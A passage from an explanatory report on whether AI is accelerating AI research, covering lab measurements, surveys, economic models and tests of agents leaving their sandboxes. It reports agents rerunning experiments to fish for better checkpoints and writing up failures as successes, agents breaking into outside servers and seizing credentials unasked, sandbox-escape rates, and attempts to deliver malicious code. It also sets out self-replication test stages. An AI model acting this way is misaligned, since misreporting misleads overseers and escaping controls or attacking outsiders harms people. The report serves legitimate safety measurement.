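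The 46% is also a share of only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and they have little reason to delegate work they expect an agent to get wrong, so it does not mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research. As a rough guide, fitting METR's type of curve to the table gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over 2 hours in October. Both are far below the work-week horizon that METR found on its own tasks.

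OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, using Epoch AI's list of more than sixty AI research tasks in six categories. In January most of the output was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny part. Fewer researchers were posting in a main technical support channel, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions after attendance fell. These changes in behavior are harder to inflate than a success rate because nobody set out to produce them as evidence of automation.

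Anthropic tries to measure how much of all its AI research work is done by AI, rather than how often AI succeeds at delegated tasks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes an index built on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (0) to full autonomy (5). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level.

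By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of the work with full autonomy. The Rundown AI notes that the index weights tasks by human working time, so a large number of trivial tasks cannot outweigh a few long ones.

The rise from 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. If a quarter of the work had been just below level 4, a small improvement would have moved all of it to level 4 and raised the index by 25 points. Publishing the full distribution across the six levels at regular intervals would show such a build-up in advance. The index also depends on Claude's judgement of Claude, and a new version of the model may rate the same work differently. Anthropic could check for this by having people rate a random sample and by running an old version of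 the rater alongside the new one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how fast Anthropic's models improve, which the index does not measure.

### Giving agents a whole project

Company data mostly cover tasks that a researcher has already defined. Two experiments tested whether agents could also do the rest of the job, including deciding what to try and when to give up.

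Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to match a recent human discovery in post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training. The discovery, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a method by which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each received a strong existing method as a baseline and 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. They had to invent a technique that beat the baseline, without internet access, and Epoch AI compared their gains with SDPO's.

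Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods it had learned. Its technique also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores after similar training times. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models nevertheless wrote up their work as a success. When they could not make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. In its reasoning, Fable 5 described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Repeating runs raises the best score by chance, even if the method is useless. If such a method's scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that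 used such agents would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time they saved.

Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training still did not fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partially reconstructing SDPO without crediting it, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Models struggled to carry out an idea they knew, so a lack of ideas was not the only obstacle.

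The comparison was demanding because SDPO was successful enough that its inventors thought it worth publishing. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to match it too. A single discovery is also weak evidence of a trend, though Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other discoveries.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with no score to maximise. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data in a table have drifted away from what a model can handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time and open access to the web, but could not look up the human findings because they were not yet public. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents'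 papers as they would grade a conference submission.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished documents. They failed on judgement, though nine of the eleven collaborators who made a forecast had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the human authors' first ideas, and dropped them after small tests on poor data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

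The agents also had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers found many of the same faults that the human experts found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but did not change their approach. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all of the same failures.

Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers. The graders knew they were grading an AI system's work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, add that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study. But the scores were low enough that a moderate bias would not have changed the verdict, and the team released its reviews for others to examine.

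Unlike Epoch AI's agents, these agents did not inflate their results, and they abandoned attractive claims when the data contradicted them. The difference may be due to the task, since Epoch AI's agents were trying to improve a number, while these were trying to answer a question. If so, honest behaviour in one kind of research is weak evidence of honest behaviour in another.

Judgement may be improving. gentic.news reports a test by Anthropic in which models chose the next step in research sessions. The best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing one good step is easier than recognising after two days that a whole approach has failed, but this kind of test is easy to repeat and could show improvement earlier than a set of graded papers. How much the missing judgement matters also depends on how AI advances. Kapoor and Narayanan expect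 fast progress on tasks where a program can check the result, such as making models cheaper to run, but doubt that this alone would lead to explosive progress.

### Asking the researchers

People who use AI can misjudge how much it helps them, so asking them is the easiest way to measure its contribution but not a reliable one. The best-known evidence is METR's 2025 randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI.

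The result is outdated as a measurement of AI, because the developers used early-2025 tools on code they already knew thoroughly. It remains more useful as evidence that skilled workers can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and found it increasingly hard to run. In February 2026 it reported that tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for developers who returned from the original trial, and 4% less for new recruits. Neither estimate clearly differed from zero. More importantly, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 4 hours by hand, and AI would cut five of them to 1 hour each and leave the others unchanged. With AI, all ten take 25 hours instead of 40. If the developer withholds the five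 that AI speeds up, the trial would show no benefit. METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the true gain, and it began changing the trial's design.

Researchers therefore have no good recent trial to calibrate surveys against, just as the reported gains have become large. In March 2026, 130 research staff at Anthropic gave a median estimate that Claude Mythos Preview raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic staff overestimated by the same factor, their real gain would be about 2.7-fold, which is still large. But nobody knows whether the same error applies to different people, different work and much better tools.

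Companies also use surveys as evidence in their safety reports, and METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Chan and colleagues note that survey answers can be biased in either direction. People may overrate a tool while it is new to them, then expect more and report less benefit once they are used to it. They also stop counting tasks they no longer think of as their own, and may leave out new work such as reading agents' logs.

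In an OpenAI survey reported by The Rundown AI, the median of 101 respondents would hypothetically trade 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Taken literally, this means a team of six with agents is worth about as much as a team of ten without them, an uplift of roughly 1.7 times. That is well below Anthropic's fourfold figure, though the companies, models and questions all differ. A gap this large is a reason to distrust any single survey number and, if the aim is to detect change, to ask the same group the same question at regular intervals.

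### From lines of code to uplift

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into the company's production software, according to figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported by The Decoder. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has argued that eight times as much merged code (code accepted into the company's software) implies an uplift above two.

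Getting from code to uplift requires an assumption about how much code contributes to research. A standard formula from economics makes it explicit. Let *C* be the amount of code, *O* everything else that researchers do, and *s* the weight of coding, between 0 and 1:

research output = *C*^*s* × *O*^(1 − *s*)

If code grows eightfold and everything else stays the same, output grows by a factor of 8^*s*, where *s* is coding's share of what makes research productive. That factor is 1.5 if the share is one fifth, 2 if it is one third, and 2.8 if it is one half. By this formula, output more than doubles if coding's share is above one third, which is plausible for engineers and less so for people who mostly design experiments.

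Several things could break the inference:

- **Longer code.** AI systems may write more lines to do the same job. If half of the increase is padding, useful code has grown only fourfold, and coding needs a weight of more than one half to give an uplift above two.
- **Less time for other work.** Reviewing and repairing AI-written code takes time. If that reduces everything else by 20%, an uplift of 2 becomes about 1.7.
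- **Other causes.** The company's staff, products and computing power have all changed since 2024, and some of the extra code would have appeared without better AI.
- **Diminishing value.** When code becomes cheap, people write programs that were not worth the effort before. The formula allows for some decline in value, but the real decline may be steeper.

Amdahl's law gives a much lower estimate. If coding took a third of researchers' time and AI made it instantaneous, research would be only 1.5 times faster. But that calculation assumes each project needs a fixed amount of code, in which case total code would also have grown only 1.5 times. The eightfold increase in code means that engineers now either produce far more code for each piece of finished work or finish far more work. The disagreement is therefore about how much the additional code is worth, which line counts don't measure.

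Anthropic reached a more cautious conclusion than Kwa. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace. Records of researchers' time would help decide between the two views. If the formula is right, the share of time spent on coding, including directing agents and checking their code, is an estimate of *s* and should stay about the same as AI improves. If the share falls sharply, other work has become the bottleneck and the true uplift is closer to Amdahl's figure.

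## Is AI making AI progress faster?

If the improvement loop is closing, AI progress should be speeding up, AI should be the main reason, and each gain should help produce the next. Each claim needs its own test because one can be true without the one after it. For example, a developer can speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people, and AI can double the pace of research once without raising it further.

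By November 2026 METR had examined the first two claims with data from inside Anthropic. Evidence on the third came mostly from economic models.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

A small METR team worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the hours of about two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

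METR published its assessment on 5 November, after Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3x or 3x.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR drew one trend line through the scores before October 2025 and another through the scores since, and found that the recent line was 1.9 times as steep (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The recent slope is about 29 points a year, according to dprkay's reading of METR's chart (dprkay, 2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

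The confidence interval covers only the scatter of the scores around the lines and assumes that METR analysed them the right way. Under other reasonable choices, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores misleading. Only the first explanation would weaken the case for acceleration. An evaluator could help decide between them by testing old and new models from several companies on tasks that no developer has seen.

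METR claims that the yearly gain in the ability of Anthropic's models on tasks with clear answers has doubled. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's claim does not imply that Anthropic is releasing models twice as often, or that its models are becoming useful in messy work twice as fast.

A single large jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year but gains an extra 14 when a bigger kind of model arrives. It rises 29 points that year, almost twice the usual amount, and 15 again the next year. The arrival of Claude Mythos Preview may have caused such a jump in Anthropic's scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could fit this explanation, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's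 chart rule it out, because their scores kept climbing faster than the old trend.

The recent change may combine a one-time jump with faster growth. dprkay redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fit the data well. Separating the two matters for forecasts because only the faster growth would continue into the next year. The recent line includes so few models that several explanations fit it.

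Estimates have risen as newer models were included. Mowshowitz notes that the system card (the document a developer publishes with a model) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave a figure of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR added the latest internal models. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured the task horizon of public models two weeks after the Anthropic assessment. It is growing much faster than its long-run trend, but that growth had already picked up before October 2025.

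### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

More compute makes better models, but compute that grows by the same factor every year produces a steady rise in the index. Kwa (2026) puts that growth at about threefold a year. Anthropic's use of more compute could therefore explain the acceleration only if compute had started growing faster around October 2025, and Lorica reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. Similarly, hiring at the usual rate is already part of the old trend, so only an unusual burst of hiring could have accelerated the index.

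New training methods are harder to rule out as a cause of faster progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML V2 test, showed no acceleration. In that test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not focused on those conditions. The test also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

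Reasoning models show that people can speed up progress with a good idea, without AI doing much of the research. They also arrived during METR's reference period, so METR compared the past year with a period that already included some fast progress.

METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Its reasons are redacted, so outsiders cannot check whether the estimate is right.

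The arithmetic starts from the extra progress. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2, the extra is 1, and 80% of that is 0.8. Without the other causes, progress would be 1.8 times as fast as before. In general, if *S* is the measured acceleration and *h* the share of it due to AI, the acceleration that remains is

1 + *h*(*S* − 1)

| Measured acceleration | Left if AI causes 80% of it | Left if AI causes half of it |
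|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative analysis) | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 1.20 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.72 | 1.45 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative analysis) | 2.52 | 1.95 |

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also arrives at about 1.7. If AI alone had doubled the pace, the total acceleration would be 2.25, which is above METR's main estimate but within its confidence interval. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

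A company could test more directly whether AI speeds up its research by giving each new internal model to some randomly chosen teams a month before the others. METR's trials with developers ran into trouble because people refused to work without AI, but in this test every team would have AI, and only its quality would differ. The comparison would measure how much a better model adds to research, but would probably understate the effect because it would miss benefits that spread between teams, such as a faster training method that everybody adopts.

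### Why doubled progress needs much faster researchers

For AI to double the overall pace of AI progress, it would have to speed up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) derives this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She took no part in METR's assessment and had not seen the redacted material.

A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A new method that gets the same result from a third of the compute triples that efficiency. Because the two factors are multiplied, their growth rates add up, so faster research raises only the efficiency part of the total growth rate.

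Say that an index normally gains 15 points a year, half from extra compute and half from better algorithms. To gain 30 points while compute goes on contributing 7.5, algorithms have to contribute 22.5, three times as much as before. If *f* is the share of normal progress that comes from algorithms, they must improve

1 + (*S* − 1) / *f*

times as fast. With *f* at one half this gives 3, and with *f* at two thirds it gives 2.5, which are the ends of Cotra's range. She then widens the range to between 2 and 3, because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

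The second step separates the researchers' work from their experiments. A new idea has to be tried out, and trying it takes compute. Cotra uses the same kind of formula that converts code into uplift:

rate of algorithmic progress = labour^*w* × experiment compute^(1 − *w*)

She gives the two inputs equal weight, so *w* is one half. If AI speeds up the labour while the compute for experiments grows as usual, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the desired speedup in algorithmic progress. Making algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires labour to be 4 to 9 times as fast.

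Her third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Normally, growth in the workforce and in compute makes up for this. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to supply more and more labour to maintain the new pace.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. In it, algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and every doubling of their efficiency doubles the labour needed to keep up the same pace. If progress then runs 2.5 times as fast as usual, sustaining that pace at first takes a labour speedup of 6.25. After four months, algorithms are 1.7 times as efficient as they would otherwise be, and the required speedup is about 11. After eight months it is about 19.

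Cotra's own estimate for the present is about 10, which she calls very uncertain. It refers to speed rather than headcount. A tenfold speedup in her sense would let each researcher do ten days of work in one day. Having ten times as many researchers would speed up the work by less, because they have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table starts from a simple case in which ideas don't get harder to find, then changes one assumption at a time.

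| Assumption | Speedup of algorithmic progress | Speedup of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Progress doubles, algorithms supply half of normal progress, labour has a weight of one half | 3 | 9 |
| AI causes only 80% of the doubling | 2.6 | 6.8 |
| Progress is only 1.4 times as fast | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Algorithms supply two thirds of normal progress | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 3 | 27 |

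Using 1.4 instead of 2 reduces the answer by almost two thirds, so the dispute over other developers' models matters as much here as anything about how research works. A low weight for labour makes the answer implausibly high, which suggests that labour has a higher weight or that something besides faster labour is contributing.

If AI agents write faster training code or stop hopeless runs early, developers can test more ideas on the same chips. If this effectively increased experiment compute by half, the simple case would need a labour speedup of 6 instead of 9. Cotra's derivation also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same proportional gain in compute and algorithms combined. If points have become easier to earn, perhaps because developers now train on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, progress has not doubled in the sense the formula requires.

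Kwa gets a lower figure from similar mathematics. Using weights suggested by Greenblatt, 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, he calculates that research and development would run twice as fast once researchers have an uplift of about 3.5. He applies the weights to research and development as a whole, without setting aside the progress that comes from larger training runs. Adding Cotra's first step before his calculation raises the required uplift to between 5 and 7.

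### What staff report

Anthropic's employees have reported increasing uplift from AI. In November 2025, the heaviest users reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3, according to figures wunan shared on LessWrong. The median in the March 2026 survey was 4. Cotra writes that by November 2026, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from internal models.

The twelvefold figure closely matches Cotra's tenfold one, as she notes. The match is weaker support than it seems, because her estimate could easily be 4 or 20 and the staff figure is informal. METR (2026) had already given little weight to an earlier Anthropic staff survey, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and their framing could have influenced the answers. The three figures also come from different groups, so they do not form a proper series.

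People may also be reporting speed when the question is about value. In a survey of technical workers that METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI made them 3 times as fast, but their median estimates of how much it multiplied the value of their work were between 1.4 and 2. Some of the extra work is worth less than the work they did before. If the twelvefold figure describes speed and the same ratio of value to speed holds at Anthropic, the value of work there has risen roughly sixfold to eightfold. That would fit the middle of Cotra's range before she allows for ideas getting harder to find.

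The amount of code that Anthropic's engineers write gives a rough independent check. It has risen eightfold, which Anthropic thinks almost certainly overstates their productivity gain. If coding makes up half of what produces research, as Kwa assumes, the rise yields an uplift of 2.8. He lowers this to about 2.5 to allow for longer code and code of little use. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, which gives some indication of how much longer the code may be.

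Raising the total uplift from 2.8 to 10 would require everything besides coding to go 12.5 times as fast. Even if code output had reached twenty times its old level by October, the other work would need to go 5 times as fast. Speedups that large are hard to believe when agents abandon good hypotheses after small tests and rarely choose the direction of research. Getting from 2.8 to 4 would only require the other work to go twice as fast, which is easier to believe. The lower half of Cotra's range therefore fits the rest of the evidence better than the upper half, unless Anthropic's internal agents have far better judgement than the ones outsiders have tested.

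### Do the gains feed further gains?

Even a large speedup can be a one-time gain, where a better tool raises output and progress then continues at a new, steady rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper by nine economists, reserves the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing. The paper distinguishes this from full automation of AI research, since a fully automated laboratory could still slow down as ideas ran out.

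Whether acceleration sustains itself depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Let *x* be the percentage by which research labour grows when AI becomes 1% more capable. Let *w* again be the weight of labour against experiment compute, and *d* the percentage by which progress from the same effort falls because ideas have become harder to find. With compute held fixed, progress speeds up if

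*x* × *w* > *d*

This simplifies the economists' conditions, but it shows what people disagree about. If *w* and *d* are both one half, *x* has to be above 1 for progress to keep speeding up. At an *x* of 1.4, each doubling of AI capability raises the rate of progress by about 15%. At 0.6, each doubling lowers the rate by about 13%, even though AI is still doing plenty of useful research.

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the nine economists, wrote about the model in a July note for METR (2026). They consider the link from more capable AI to faster algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the model, and call their estimates of its numbers very loose. Acceleration could fade for lack of data, computing power or experiments, or because AI became good only at narrow kinds of research. They do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, so they cannot rule out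 a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI self-improvement like an epidemic, using a reproduction number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. Above 1, a gain leads to larger gains in later generations of models, and below 1 the effects die away. At 0.5, a 10-point gain brings another 5 points, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. AI then doubles the benefit of every human discovery without runaway growth. At 1.1 the gains compound, but after three generations they are only a third larger, which would be easy to miss in noisy scores. A measured acceleration may therefore appear only after the feedback has become self-sustaining, or may occur when it has not.

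METR's index estimate cannot settle whether progress is compounding, because it compares two straight lines, and compounding would bend the recent line upwards. But if Cotra is right that ideas are getting harder to find, AI has to contribute more each month just to keep progress on the steeper straight line.

### Bottlenecks and public discoveries

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. The finding covers only that year and is little help in predicting what happens when research labour becomes far more plentiful than the chips needed to test ideas.

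In interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, most AI researchers said the main constraint on progress was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so more thinking would not help enormously. In a separate analysis, Forethought found that AI software was probably improving faster than the research effort behind it was growing, which would be enough for progress to keep accelerating as AI improves AI. Forethought also named the fixed amount of computing power as a major obstacle.

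Data from before the recent acceleration do not show how far labour can replace compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and two versions of their model gave divergent results.

One common formula for inputs that substitute poorly for each other can be applied to research, with labour and experiment compute weighted equally. If compute stays fixed, research can then never go more than twice as fast, however fast the labour becomes, so algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would require more compute. Davidson (2026) argues along these lines in *Updates from METR report* that the speedup observed in METR's assessment rules out the strongest views of compute as a bottleneck, provided that AI labour caused the speedup. Compute could still become the limit somewhat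 later, which he had always thought more plausible.

Davidson divides the loop into the same links as the inequality above. Compared with his earlier view, he now thinks that more capable AI adds much more research labour, that this labour adds somewhat more to total research, and that research yields slightly more progress. If AI did not cause the recent speedup, something else must have made progress easier, which would also strengthen the loop. He finds the case that progress would accelerate after full automation stronger than before, but not overwhelming.

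Public records of discoveries give reasons for doubt. If AI had greatly sped up research in general, the effect should also appear outside AI companies. For METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Nate Rush collected time series of discoveries up to August and looked for a change in slope around January 2026. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had 6 reported in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had already accelerated somewhat.

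The seven series on algorithms, the field closest to AI research, showed no clear acceleration:

- **nanoGPT speedrun.** In this contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, five contributions came from AI and made up a fairly small share of the total gain. Progress had been regular since September 2025, possibly with some AI help that nobody recorded.
- **CIFAR-10 speedrun.** An AI system cut the record for training an image classifier from 2.59 seconds by about 23%, a gain that is not outstanding by the contest's standards.
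- **Stockfish.** The chess program gained about 50 rating points a year from 2013 to 2026, with no sign of a faster rise.
- **Gurobi.** Yearly releases of this optimisation software became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster from 2022 to 2025. There was no 2026 release to judge.

The other three track data compression, a library of hard optimisation problems and the theoretical cost of multiplying matrices.

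Cunningham and Rush find the result puzzling, because several groups had reported that AI could improve algorithms cheaply. One possible explanation is that people have spent far more money on finding vulnerabilities than on improving algorithms. Companies may also keep their best algorithms secret, in which case the public series miss the discoveries that matter for the loop. Secrecy cannot explain the results for Stockfish or the matrix record, but those are old problems where people have already found most of the easy gains, so they may be a poor guide to a young field such as language model training. The nanoGPT contest is the most relevant of the seven, since it measures training efficiency directly, and its results are mixed.

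Forecasters read the same evidence differently. Lifland and colleagues, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup from AI is five months ahead of that scenario's timeline. They now expect that during 2027 a company would, roughly, rather keep its AI systems that do research than the best human team working without AI. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation of compounding gains gives superintelligence within a year. Davidson is less confident that there will be an intelligence explosion, but he expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it did not keep accelerating. He thinks people could not handle that pace either.

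Another year of index scores would help distinguish these views. At the present rate, Anthropic's score would rise by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027. A rise of 40 points, with compute and headcount growing as before, would suggest that the gains are compounding, while a return towards 15 would suggest that the past year was mostly a one-time jump. Scores every few months would give earlier warning, if Anthropic published them with the growth of its training compute, experiment compute and research staff.

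## Do AI agents act or persist outside the environments they are given?

AI agents sometimes act outside the environments they are given. In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers, and an agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software. Nobody had told them to do either. People need separate answers to four questions before events like these can serve as an early warning.

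| Question | Main evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Can agents obtain resources and copy themselves? | Tests of the separate skills | Whether the skills add up to a lasting copy outside a test |
| Will they cross a boundary when a task tempts them to? | Tests with staged temptations | How often real work offers such temptations |
| How often do they cross one with real effects? | Incidents and searches of company logs | A common definition and complete reporting |
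| Does anything keep running after the task should have ended? | Incidents | Regular measurement |

### Tests of self-replication

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published RepliBench, an early test of whether AI agents could copy themselves. It divides the process into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, installing the copy on other computers, and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud computers, but they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

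Those scores are out of date, because the leading models of late 2026 can complete far longer tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. The division into stages is still useful, because an agent has to complete all four to replicate. If the stages are independent, an agent that succeeds at each one 70% of the time will complete all four only 24% of the time. At 90% per stage, it will complete all four 66% of the time. Scores on the stages could therefore rise steadily for a while before the ability to replicate rises sharply.

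Later tests measure some of the same abilities. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) requires a working copy that persists and can spread across different computing environments. It grades replication and persistence on separate scales, so an agent whose copies stop at the next restart could score well on replication but badly on persistence. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces a benchmark for an earlier step, breaking out of the container an agent works in.

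RepliBench tests whether models can obtain resources, and AI agents have now done so in a real incident. In the July incident at OpenAI, agents acquired passwords and control of outside servers, against real defences and without instructions to do so. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any agent copying a model's weights, so evidence about full replication still has to come from tests. Those tests measure what a model can do when asked, so they don't show what it would do unasked.

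### Tempting agents to leave a sandbox

Anthropic's Siren test measures how readily an AI agent will leave its sandbox. According to *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026), the test gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something useful outside, such as a file or a password. The instructions may stress urgency or ask for a thorough search, but they never tell or allow the agent to leave. Anthropic built 26 flawed sandboxes and more than 1,700 scenarios, all inside a second, hardened sandbox, according to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the test. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

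When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported that the model had used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Claude Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is not meaningful, since it amounts to three or four cases over 1,700 scenarios. The fall from 39% is far too large to be chance.

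The rate Siren reports depends on what counts as crossing. Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They used what they found there without reasonable authorisation in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% for Mythos 5 and 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. The 3.1% figure falls between those two ranges, probably because it counts all use of outside credentials and files, including use that the agent had some grounds to think acceptable. Comparing two models, or two years, requires figures that use the same definition.

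The rate is also conditional on temptation. The number of crossings to expect in real use is

crossings = runs × share of runs with an opportunity × crossing rate

Siren estimates only the last term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents carry out 10 million runs a month and that 1 in 10,000 has both a gap in the sandbox and something useful beyond it. Those 1,000 opportunities would lead to 390 crossings at Mythos 5's rate and 31 at Mythos 5.2's. But O’Rahilly and Kaviani point out that more capable models get better at finding ways out. If a new model found ten times as many gaps, the lower rate would lead to 310 crossings, which would erase most of the improvement.

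A second test gives some idea of how well such rates carry over to other situations. In a UK AISI report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone unconnected to the challenge. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Claude Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

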